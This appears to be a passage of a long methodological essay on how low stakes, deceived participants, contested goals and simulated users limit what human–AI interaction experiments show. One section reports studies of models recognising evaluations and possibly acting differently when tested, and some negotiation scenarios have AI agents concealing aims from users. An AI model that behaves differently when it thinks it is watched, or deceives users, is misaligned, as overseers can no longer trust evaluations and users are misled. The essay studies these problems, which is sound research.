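When people make a decision, only their belief about whether the consequences are real can affect it. A trainee who thinks an order is for practice will not pack it more carefully because a customer is waiting. The actual consequences affect behavior once people learn of them, for example when the customer complains and the trainee checks the next order twice. Convincing participants that simulated consequences are real can therefore reproduce a first decision, but not the habits people form after many mistakes that did real harm.

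### How a cost changes a conversation

Whether it is worth checking an assistant's work depends on what a mistake costs. Roughly, a check pays for itself when

`p × d × L > c`

- `p` is the probability that the assistant has made a mistake.
- `d` is the share of mistakes that a check catches.
- `L` is the time a mistake costs the person.
- `c` is the time the check takes.

Suppose participants in the invented storeroom can spend five seconds checking the chosen object before accepting it, and that this catches 90% of mistakes. On screen, a mistake loses them about four seconds, because the next round starts at once. Even with Assistant A, which is wrong 40% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.4 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.4 seconds, less than the five it takes, so a sensible participant skips it. In a real storeroom, a wrong box might waste 20 minutes, so the same check would save an average of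 0.4 × 0.9 × 1,200 = 432 seconds.

If workers there always check, and the assistant corrects every mistake they catch, A's success rate rises from 60% to 96% and B's from 80% to 98%. The gain from asking a question shrinks from 20 points to 2, although neither assistant has changed. B still saves the workers many corrections, but the success rate no longer reflects that. The stakes are an effect modifier, and the transport formula cannot correct for them because the experiment contains no rounds in which a mistake has serious consequences.

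Stakes can also change what people are willing to say. A worker who admits to dropping a box might have to pay for the damage, while a participant in a simulation loses nothing by admitting it. The risk of blame can affect answers even to harmless questions. If Assistant B records every answer, a worker may prefer to answer vaguely, because someone who says "the large one" could later be blamed for a wrong delivery.

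Participants in a simulation can follow a doubtful suggestion just to see whether the assistant is any good, because a mistake has no real consequences. People who could lose a customer by doing so may rely on the assistant less. Stress may also make people misread a question they would have understood at a desk. Asking again takes a participant a few seconds, but in a real workplace it may keep a driver and two colleagues waiting at the loading bay.

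High stakes give people more reason both to want a clarifying question and to resent it. We cannot tell by reasoning alone which effect is stronger, or whether the 20 points from the invented storeroom is too high or too low.

### Looking real and feeling real

One response is to make the simulated world more lifelike. Whether this helps depends on how it affects the participants. In *Methodological Middle Spaces*, Aghajari, Baumer and colleagues (2023) discuss the problem for AI-mediated communication, in which software suggests, changes or writes people's messages to each other. They use an old distinction from social psychology between mundane realism, which a study has if its events resemble ordinary life, and experimental realism, which it has if it involves the participants and makes them take the situation seriously. They consider experimental realism more important. A plain text chat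 may absorb people more than a detailed picture of a warehouse does.

The usual methods each give something up:

- With screenshots or written scenarios, researchers control every detail and can recruit thousands of people, but participants only imagine using the system. Aghajari and colleagues warn that such studies may reveal more about people's opinions of AI than about what it does to a conversation.
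- With a commercial app, the interaction is real, but researchers cannot change how the AI works. They also depend on the company. Google closed its messaging app Allo right after one team's first experiment with it, so a follow-up was virtually impossible.
- With a hidden human "wizard", participants have a convincing partner that researchers can control, but every session needs a person behind the scenes.

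Aghajari and colleagues recommend compromising a little on everything instead of giving up one thing entirely. They built a chat platform, Moshi, for this purpose and describe a possible experiment on it in which two English speakers each believe that the other writes Chinese and that the software translates. In fact, each reads the other's original English, and the Chinese on the screen is random text. Researchers could then study how people treat a partner they think they can reach only through a machine, while controlling exactly what that machine appears to do.

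This design could well make people care about the conversation, but it gives them little to lose if the translation is wrong. Even a healthy participant who is absorbed in playing a patient with chest pain lacks the strong reason a real patient has to check each translated sentence.

Appearance still matters in studies of how people perceive a system. Wienrich and Latoschik (2021), in *eXtended Artificial Intelligence*, recommend virtual reality for such studies because changing a simulated robot's body is much cheaper than building another real robot. In one of their two experiments, they varied the appearance of a system that gave recommendations in a quiz game. They report an "Eliza effect", the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has, named after a 1960s chatbot. Because this kind of finding concerns perception, it can't be used to predict whether people would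 follow the same recommendation if their savings were at stake.

### Scripted systems presented as AI

Often these experiments use no AI. *The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), a draft blog post on deception in such experiments, contrasts experimental economists, who have a strong norm against telling participants falsehoods, with researchers in human–computer interaction, who often do so.

One of his examples is a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues. Participants saw a picture of a meal with its main ingredients and had to replace one to make the meal low in carbohydrates. They got advice from a "simulated AI" that the researchers had designed to recognise the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers wanted to control how often it erred and in what way, which no trained model would have allowed.

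If participants believed the scripted AI was real, their decisions should resemble those they would make with a real system that gave the same advice. But a real system's mistakes often follow patterns that a script includes only if its writer thought of them. For instance, a real system may fail mostly on dark photographs, and its users may learn to ignore its advice on them.

Collins also describes a 2022 study in which Rastogi and colleagues tested whether they could reduce people's reliance on an AI's advice. To create that reliance, they told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice trials that matched this figure. Its accuracy was 70.8% on the full training data and 66.5% on the test data. They defended the exaggeration as realistic because a system may do worse than advertised under new conditions. That is true of some real cases, but participants could not have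 discovered the true accuracy from 15 practice trials chosen to match the false figure, whereas an employee who uses a system every day has months to discover it.

Collins suspects that many participants in the experiments of the last decade did not believe that their AI partner was really an AI. He offers no measurements, but researchers can easily test this by asking participants afterwards. They can also avoid the problem by building the system they describe, as Lai and colleagues did in 2022 for a study of content moderation. Language models have made it much easier to supply a real AI partner, but researchers have less control over what it says.

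### The same choice on paper and in the laboratory

Moral psychologists often ask people about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will kill only one. Hardly anyone ever faces this choice, so *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used a version that seemed real. Each student came into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. 192 students faced this choice, and another 83 read a description of it and said what they would do.

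On paper, 34% of the students would have left the shock to the five mice, but only 16% did so in front of the cages. People were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five than the written answers suggested. Bostyn and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people were more willing to harm others for money in a real situation than in a hypothetical one. One possible reason for both results is that people give up nothing by choosing a noble answer on paper.

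No mouse was at risk in either group, so the groups differed in what people believed and in everything else that separates reading a scenario from being in the room. The students in the room had a countdown, live animals in front of them and an experimenter behind them. The article also does not describe random assignment to the two groups, although all the students came from the same pool. We therefore cannot attribute the whole 18-point difference to the apparent consequences.

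Asked afterwards, the students said they had been 55% certain on average that no shocks would come. Only 12 had been completely certain, and most reported feeling very uncomfortable. The results stayed the same when Bostyn and colleagues left out the most sceptical students. If doubt had made students act as they would on paper 55% of the time, those cases alone would have produced 0.55 × 34% = 19% who did not press the button, more than the 16% observed. With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that even a shock students only half believe in feels different from one described on paper.

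Critics objected that the deception itself could have made participants suspicious. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) answered that using real shocks would have changed nothing, because the students made their decision before they could know whether the mice would be shocked. This seems right for a single session. Bostyn and Roets also admitted that deceived participants may become more distrustful in later studies, which is economists' main worry.

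The original article on the mouse experiment also concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. The students had answered ten written dilemmas. Their answers significantly predicted the choices of those who were only asked what they would do about the mice, but not the choices of those who faced the decision in the room. Two critics, Evans and Brandt, pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets conceded the point and called the test "dramatically underpowered", meaning that the study had too few participants to detect such a difference reliably. The written answers did predict how much the students in the room doubted their decision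 and how uncomfortable they felt.

### Choices that cost something

Researchers can avoid both pretence and deception by letting people take real actions. Two large persuasion studies did this with conversations between people and AI systems.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models talk to British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To be counted as signing, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and complete every step. Participants who discussed a petition were more likely to sign than those who chatted with an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in another.

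Participants also said what they thought of the petition, without committing to anything. A conversation's effect on these opinions was a poor guide to its effect on signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points, so a campaign that chose its strategy by questionnaire might have picked the least effective of the eight for collecting signatures.

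Fifteen and eight data points are few for a correlation, and all eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which leaves little variation to explain. So the study does not prove that opinions and actions are unrelated. A further analysis suggests that they might not change together because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did.

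The second study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the last of its four experiments, participants had a text conversation with either the language model Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to that charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

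| Partner | Share of the £1 bonus donated, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI | +21.3 points |
| Professional canvasser | +6.6 points |

One point is a penny, so the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. In an earlier experiment that measured only opinions, the AI also did better than canvassers from the same firm, by 5.9 points on a 100-point scale. The AI therefore led both when people stated opinions and when they gave real money. However, the researchers gave the AI a different strategy for the donations, partly because the petition study had shown that the best strategy for changing opinions was not the best for prompting action.

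Participants knew the donations were real, but the experiment still differed greatly from ordinary giving. The money was a bonus they had just received, and the researchers call a pound low-stakes. They were also paid for their attention, for a median of ten minutes, whereas most people can end an ordinary appeal by closing a chat window or a front door. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the result does not show how people respond to a fundraiser they know is an AI.

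About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI's earlier appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave. A real payment makes the immediate decision more credible, but a charity that hopes for regular donors would also need people to give later.

### When a model recognises the test

The AI system in a simulation may also behave differently if it recognizes the scene as artificial, just as a person who knows that no mice will be hurt might press any button. The system might take actions that it would not take in real use, or fail to take ones that it would.

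*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises what others measured in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted aims. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training of its later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures cover only what a model writes down. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention a test less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise it.

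Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about where each one came from. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that classified it as an evaluation. They summarised the scores with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the commercial models the newest in each family did best.

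These models can clearly tell many tests from real use when asked. Some of this may be easy and require no deep insight into their own situation, since the tests in the collection were mostly short questions and answers, while a larger share of the real transcripts came from coding sessions. Style also mattered, as all the models in one comparison judged transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked, provided it answers honestly, which they could not check. They did not measure whether recognising a test changes what a model does.

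The experimenter needs to know both how often an assistant identifies a situation as a test and how much its behaviour then changes. Suppose an assistant reports a broken box 95% of the time when it identifies a situation as a test and 60% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of the simulated rounds as tests, it will report 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88% of breakages in the experiment. In a real storeroom, where it mistakes one delivery in ten for a test, it will report only 63.5%. If it reported 60% either way, recognising the test would not distort the result.

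Researchers can study how test cues affect a model's behaviour by changing the cue while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a trait so that researchers can study it. This one produces a certain marker more often when it takes its situation for a test. The marker became more frequent when the instructions said that this was an evaluation, and its frequency fell close to zero when they said that it was not. Telling the model that it was in real use had a much weaker effect than telling it that this was not a test, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a model in real use. Because the model was given this trait deliberately, the experiment shows that behaviour can depend on test cues, but not how often it does in ordinary models.

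Li and colleagues also mention several studies that shifted safety-relevant behaviour by directly changing a model's internal activity along directions associated with recognising tests. These results are closer to evidence about ordinary models, though the interventions may also change other things.

A model may act differently in a test because it is hiding something or because it is giving the researchers what they seem to want. Human participants are known to do the latter when they guess the purpose of a study. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models trained to be more sycophantic, or eager to please, appeared better at detecting the cues of a test. In one model, strengthening features linked to sycophancy raised its recognition of tests about as much as strengthening features linked to scheming. A model that misbehaves in a simulated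 scene may therefore be doing what the scenario seems to call for, and would not necessarily misbehave in a real office.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation can skew the results in either direction. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, behave badly because it thinks nothing in the scene is real, or do worse than it could on a test of ability. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results seemed unreliable.

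Making the environment more realistic can remove only some of the cues that a scenario is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes cues in the environment, such as an implausible file system, from cues in the task. An experimenter can fix the file system, but a task that nobody would yet entrust to an AI system is still good reason to suspect a test. The students in the mouse experiment had a similar clue, since people are rarely given a button that decides which mice receive a shock.

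### Which findings survive low stakes

When an experiment has no real consequences, its findings about comprehension and ability are the most likely to carry over to real settings. If participants in a simulated storeroom understand the question "the large one or the small one?", workers in a real one will probably understand it too, unless noise or stress gets in the way. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a bored participant may not have tried and a model may have underperformed after recognising the test. With human participants, the experimenter can check for low effort by paying for correct answers and seeing whether the results improve.

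Reliance, disclosure and honesty are choices, so they depend on their consequences. Someone who accepts an assistant's every suggestion when only points are at stake may check each one when a real customer depends on the result. People who tell a chatbot about a fictional debt may not mention their own. An AI system that admits its mistakes in a scenario it identifies as a test may not admit them elsewhere.

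An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about such choices can at least vary the stakes. In the petition study, some participants could give away a bonus of £2 to £4, while others had a smaller one. The conversations increased donations by 12p in the larger-bonus group and by 8p overall, so the effect in pence grew with the bonus. As a share of the bonus, the increase was between 3% and 6% in the larger-bonus group and 4.9% overall, so the share did not obviously change. This gives some reason to expect a similar share at £5, but little reason to expect it at a month's wages.

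## Fixed scores and contested goals

A goal is contested when the people it affects disagree about what it should be or how much it matters. In the invented storeroom, a round succeeds when the assistant fetches the object in the picture, and nobody can dispute the result. In a real storeroom, two workers may know all the facts about a delivery and still disagree about whether it went well, because they wanted different things from it. An experimenter can often discover an unwritten norm by asking people what they object to, but asking about a contested goal may only confirm that they disagree.

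### The weight inside a score

Suppose that Marta, one of the workers in the invented storeroom, asks the assistant for the only trolley while her colleague Owen is using it. If the assistant brings it at once, Marta gains 3 units of whatever the experimenter measures and Owen loses 2. To say whether this was a good reply, somebody has to decide how much each of them counts. If Marta has weight `w`, between 0 and 1, and Owen has the rest, then

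`value = 3w − 2(1 − w) = 5w − 2`

The value is positive only when `w` exceeds 0.4. With equal weights, the reply is slightly good, at +0.5. If Owen's delivery is urgent and the company gives him a weight of 0.7, the same reply is bad, at −0.5.

The assistant could also wait until Owen has finished, which would gain Marta 2 units and cost Owen nothing. The value of waiting is `2w`, so the weight also decides which of the two replies is better:

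| Weight on Marta | Bring the trolley at once | Wait for Owen | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | at once |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | wait |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | wait |

Bringing the trolley at once is better only when `w` is above two thirds. An experimenter who scores whether the user got what she asked for sets `w` to 1, probably without noticing, because a simulation with one user doesn't include Owen. More rounds would improve the estimates of the 3 and the 2 but wouldn't help determine the right `w`.

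Even comparing the 3 with the 2 requires assuming that a unit means the same to both workers. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call it questionable to weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's, and point out that doing so may reward people who exaggerate. If Owen learns how the assistant decides, for example, he has a reason to report a loss of 10.

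### Negotiating with simulated and real people

Most studies of human–AI interaction give the person and the AI the same goal. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when their goals partly conflict. They first ran 2,000 dialogues on a version of Sotopia, with the language model GPT-4o playing both the AI agent and the human. Then 290 people took over the human part in the same scenarios.

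In two of the five scenarios, an AI hiring manager and a job candidate negotiate a salary between $100,000 and $120,000 and a starting date between June 1 and August 1. Each side has a private point value for every option. In what Cohen and colleagues call the high-stakes version, the points are zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. The candidate gets up to 6,000 points for a high salary and up to 2,400 for an early start, while the manager gets the same amounts for a low salary and a late start. In the low-stakes version, an early start is worth at most 800 points to the candidate, and everything else stays the same.

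That change makes a bargain possible. Suppose the two have provisionally agreed on June 1, and the manager offers $5,000 more for a start on August 1. In the low-stakes version, the candidate loses 800 points on the date and gains 1,500 on the salary, while the manager gains 2,400 and loses 1,500, so both are better off. In the zero-sum version, the same exchange would leave the candidate 900 points worse off overall.

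In the other three scenarios, the AI agent has a reason to conceal something. A shopping assistant's goal is to sell a customer an expensive laptop when a cheaper one would do. Another assistant's goal is to introduce a software developer to an entrepreneur who is really interested in sustainable fashion. An airport kiosk run by a health organisation has information that travel restrictions are stricter than travellers have heard, and its goal is to avoid a panic.

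Cohen and colleagues varied five attributes of the AI agent: transparency, warmth, expertise, adaptability and its ability to infer what its partner thinks. A highly transparent agent occasionally shared some of its private reasoning with its partner. In the simulations, they also varied the human character's extraversion and agreeableness. They could not assign personalities to real people, so they measured these traits with a questionnaire.

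In the simulated negotiations, the candidates' personalities mattered most, and the AI's attributes made little difference. Extraverted candidates sounded warmer, and agreeable ones scored fewer points. With real people the pattern reversed, and the AI's attributes, especially transparency, had the strongest effects. A designer who had seen only the simulations might have concluded that it hardly matters whether an AI negotiator shows its reasoning.

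In the two negotiations with real people, transparency also lowered the points in the zero-sum version and raised them in the other. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it helps the two sides find a bargain when there is one. For example, a candidate who reads that the manager cares about an August start can ask for money in return. The zero-sum version has no such bargain, so transparency only exposes the AI's strategy. This explanation fits the payoffs, but the experiment did not test it separately. Whether transparency did harm in the zero-sum version also depends on whose points one counts, because the two sides' points in a deal always add up to 8,400 and any fall for one side is a gain for the other.

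People's own ratings did not match the points. In both versions, transparency made people feel they had achieved less and that the AI was less truthful.

The laptop scenario produced a sharper contradiction. A language model that rated the conversations with real people gave the transparent agent higher marks for truthfulness, but the people gave it lower ones. Both ratings could be reasonable. The model was classifying what the agent said as truthful, partly deceptive or false, whereas a customer who reads in the agent's reasoning that it hopes to sell a more expensive laptop may trust it less, even if everything it then says is true. The experimenter has to decide whether "truthful" means making accurate statements or deserving trust, because transparency raises the score under the first definition and lowers it under the second. Tau-bench's automatic reward can also differ from users'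 judgements.

In the laptop scenario, transparency lowered the model's rating of truthfulness when the customer was simulated but raised it when a real person played the customer. The scenario, AI agent and evaluation method were the same in both versions, so the simulated customer was evidently a poor substitute here.

### How far the negotiation results go

The contrast between personality and AI attributes is less certain than it looks. Half of the simulated characters were low in agreeableness, but only 25 of the 290 real participants were, and in one scenario only two of 58 were. With so few disagreeable participants, the study was unlikely to detect an effect of agreeableness. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain why personality seemed to matter little.

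The reversals between scenarios also come from small groups. The plan called for 13 people on each side of the transparency comparison. The software that estimated the causal effects does not provide conventional significance tests, so Cohen and colleagues ask readers to compare the relative strength of the effects instead. Some of the reversals may well disappear in a larger study.

All the AI agents and simulated people came from one family of models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The paper reports 2,000 dialogues but describes ten for each of 100 combinations, which makes 1,000. The printed instructions for each negotiation give 6,000 points for one starting date, but the payoff table gives 600. If the agents received the instructions in that form, the high-stakes negotiation was not zero-sum.

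A repeat of the study could fix all these problems, but the points would still be artificial. Cohen and colleagues told each candidate exactly what a June start was worth. A real candidate may not know this until the manager mentions that the team is away in July, or that starting in August would mean paying rent in two cities.

### Aims that change during a conversation

In the invented storeroom, the person's goal throughout the round is the object in the picture. If Assistant B asks "the large one or the small one?" and the person realises that a trolley would be more useful than either, the round counts as a failure. A real worker might find the question useful because it led them to a better option.

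Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, let participants choose their own goals. Their 164 participants each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The two could settle four issues: a refund, the buyer's negative review of the seller, the seller's negative review of the buyer, and apologies. Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues. Some sellers had no mediator, some had another participant as mediator, and some had an AI mediator built on GPT-5.

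The AI mediators were significantly better than novice human mediators at reducing negative emotion, and they suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that they helped more in disputes where both sides could gain from a trade, a result that Hale and Gratch call marginally significant.

After the dispute, Hale and Gratch asked the sellers to state their preferences again. The average rank correlation with the first answers was 0.58, where 1 means the issues kept the same order and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. Some sellers may have changed their minds while talking. Others may have decided afterwards that they had wanted what they got, or divided the points carelessly the first time. A group that answered twice without a dispute in between would help separate these explanations.

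The score multiplies the points for each issue by how far the seller got their way on it, so any real change in the seller's priorities can change the score for the same deal. For example, a hypothetical seller might at first give 40 points to avoiding a refund, 30 to removing the buyer's review, 15 to keeping their own review and 15 to an apology. They give a full refund, get the buyer's review removed, keep their own and receive no apology. Under the original weights, the deal is worth 30 + 15 = 45 points. If the seller has realised during the dispute that the bad review matters far more than the money, and now gives 50 points to removing it and 20 to avoiding a refund, the same deal is worth 50 + 15 = 65 points.

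Hale and Gratch paid a bonus based on the seller's stated preferences, to encourage people to take those preferences seriously. The bonus makes the score meaningful, but it also gives sellers a reason to pursue aims they may no longer believe in, whereas someone in a real dispute can drop a demand without losing a bonus.

This possibility matters for proposals such as *Habermolt* (2026), in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* argues that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but the people who hold them must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. However, a representative given only its owner's initial aims would keep arguing for them, even though the owner might have given them up after hearing the other side.

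### People who are not in the conversation

Hale and Gratch also add the buyer's and seller's points together to measure their joint gains. The AI buyer always gave 14 points to keeping its review, while the human sellers gave an average of about 30 points to having it removed. Removing the review therefore raises the joint score by about 16 points on average, so a mediator who wants a high joint score has good reason to suggest it.

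Later shoppers would no longer see the review. They would lose a warning if it was accurate and be better off without it if it was unfair. The joint score is the same in both cases because it adds only the buyer's and the seller's points. That may be neutral between the two of them, but it gives no weight to anyone else.

Cohen and colleagues' scenarios also involve people outside the conversation. In the hiring negotiations, an equally qualified candidate on the waiting list would accept the job, so a breakdown in the talks could benefit that candidate even though it is a failure for the two negotiators. In the airport scenario, the traveller intends to publish the answers in a travel guide, so a reassuring half-truth from the kiosk could mislead many readers.

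An experimenter can include shoppers' or readers' losses in the score, but someone then has to estimate those losses and decide how much weight to give them. Unlike the seller, the shoppers and readers are not present to correct a bad estimate. Asking a sample of real shoppers would help estimate the losses, but someone would still have to decide how much a hundred shoppers' small losses should count against one seller's livelihood.

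### What agreement in a study shows about politics

The best-known experiment on AI mediation between people who disagree is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never talked to each other. Each wrote a private opinion, and the system then worked as follows:

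1. One language model wrote many possible group statements.
2. A second model predicted how each member would rank them.
3. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings and selected the most promising statements.
4. The members ranked these, and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members ranked those.

Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with some training and a bonus for success, not professionals.

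The members' own views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured group agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average rose by about 8 points. If one person in a three-to-two group joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise is roughly what one such switch in every five discussions would produce. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

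Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. This suggests that the mediated statements, and not just exposure to other views, increased agreement. It does not show that mediation works better than ordinary discussion, because members of these groups could not answer each other either.

Small groups can also each become unanimous without bringing the country closer to agreement, if they settle on opposite sides. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. They found some evidence that opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not shift at all. The study gives reason to expect agreement on some divisive questions, but less so where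 people have taken sides for years.

For some group tasks, agreement is easy to evaluate because there is a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose between candidates, one of whom was the best by design, and each participant knew only some of the facts. The researchers could check whether a group had agreed on the best candidate. Nobody can check an agreement about Brexit in this way, so Tessler and colleagues measured how strongly people endorsed it.

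Endorsement can mean several things. Tessler and colleagues point out that someone may endorse a statement as a fair summary of a continuing disagreement. Everyone in a group might endorse "We all want decent wages but differ on how high the minimum should be", but that statement wouldn't help a government decide where to set the minimum wage.

Choosing a voting rule also means choosing how much weight each member's preferences get. Suppose four members of a group of five would rate statement P at 6 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it at 1, while all five would rate statement Q at 4. P has the higher average, 5 against 4, and would win a majority vote. A rule based only on the least satisfied member's rating would select Q. Researchers tested both kinds of rule in a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. The machine itself uses rankings, which avoid comparing how strongly people feel, but P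 would still win under rankings even though the fifth member prefers Q.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from Volpe and Palomo Hernández. Volpe argues that optimising a system for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The study succeeded by the standards of one such view. Someone who thinks politics should make disagreements clearer could see the same rise in agreement and worry that people had stopped voicing some of their views.

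Tessler and colleagues list many open questions in their 2026 paper, including whether people would take part in good faith if real political stakes were involved. The system assumes that members state their opinions sincerely, but some might learn, after using it several times, which exaggerations move the group statement in their direction. Participants in the experiments had little reason to exaggerate, since no law depended on the result. The researchers had also vetted the questions to avoid provoking offensive remarks, whereas politicians sometimes choose questions because they are provocative.

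A study can also keep people in a conversation they would otherwise avoid. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) warns that communication may look consensual because people have sorted themselves into like-minded groups and those who felt unheard have left. Participants paid for an hour are likely to stay. The same paper reports a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues in which AI suggestions for more polite wording improved political conversations without systematically changing participants' policy positions. A study may produce better conversations without more agreement, or the reverse.

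Political decisions also depend on much that happens outside conversations between citizens. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik, who commented on the Habermas Machine study and others in the same issue of *Science*, argue that anyone who wants to protect democracy must study institutions, voting rules and political leaders as closely as individual citizens (quoted in Ball, *Can science save democracy*). A party leader may agree with every word of a group statement and still oppose it in parliament, because her members would replace her if she didn't.

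Political decisions often have to be made without agreement, so it matters most whether the losing side accepts them. Political scientists call this losers' consent. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) aimed for this rather than consensus. Their system interviewed people by voice about their lives and work, then let them explore a display of other people's predicted positions and listen to recordings of the experiences behind those positions. Participants then learned how the majority had voted on proposals such as a minimum wage of $30 an hour.

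In a randomised experiment with 181 people, the display increased trust, understanding of others and the perceived legitimacy of the decisions, even though every participant encountered decisions they had voted against. It did not consistently make people more willing to talk to those they disagreed with. Perceived legitimacy among people who were outvoted is closer to what a democracy needs than a preferred group statement. But being outvoted had no other consequences for the participants. An employer who considers a decision fair in a study might feel differently if she had to pay the new wage from her own budget.

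### Varying the goals

An experimenter can answer much of this by varying the goals. Instead of fixing `w` at 1, she can calculate the result for many weights and report where it changes. For the invented trolley, two calculations are enough because the value is linear in `w`. If everyone concerned puts Marta's weight between 0.5 and 0.8, the value of bringing the trolley at once lies between 0.5 and 2, so they can agree that bringing it was better than doing nothing without agreeing on the weight. They can't agree on this if somebody argues for a weight of 0.3, which gives a value of −0.5.

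A reply that helped both Marta and Owen would be good for any weight `w`, so experimenters could look for such replies first. Cohen and colleagues' two negotiations show why it is worth varying the goals even a little. If they had run only the low-stakes version, transparency would have looked like a way to raise the points, but one change to the candidate's payoffs reversed that result.

A result that survives this kind of variation is robust over the listed goals but may still fail for a missing one. Suppose a driver is waiting for Owen's delivery and loses 4 units when the trolley goes to Marta. With weights of 0.4 for Marta, 0.3 for Owen and 0.3 for the driver, the value of sending it to Marta is 1.2 − 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. Without the driver, and with the same ratio between Marta's and Owen's weights, it would be about +0.9. Varying only Marta's and Owen's weights would not reveal the driver's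 loss.

The experimenter can add the driver once somebody mentions him. But who belongs on the list, and who may add to it, is partly a question of authority. The company may think it should decide, since it pays for the assistant. The workers may disagree, and the driver works for somebody else. Hale and Gratch let their sellers weight four issues freely but not choose the issues themselves, so a seller who mainly wanted the website to change its returns policy could not assign points to that goal.

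Tessler and colleagues describe a case in which the affected people changed the list of factors to be weighed. In the early 2000s, the US system for allocating donated kidneys took account of how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was expected to add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people who had looked after their health, and whether it ignored how urgently some patients needed a transplant. After many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm weighed ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. A simulation could have tested every possible balance between the original two factors in an afternoon, but much of the value of the 20-year consultation lay in the considerations it added.

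## Language models in place of human participants

In the negotiations that Cohen and colleagues studied, replacing simulated people with real ones changed which features of the AI seemed to matter. Researchers often skip this comparison because they use simulated people to avoid the cost of recruiting real ones. Several recent studies that made the comparison found an almost perfect match in some respects, but in one case the simulated effect was almost ten times too large.

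### How researchers build a simulated user

A simulated user needs a goal, a way of taking turns and a rule for when to stop, and it usually has a persona too. In the invented storeroom, the experimenter could tell a language model that it is a new employee who wants the large red box, and that it should send one message at a time and write "done" once it has the box. A program then passes messages between the model and the assistant until the model writes "done". The assistant never sees the instructions, so it has to learn from the conversation what the user wants, as it would with a person.

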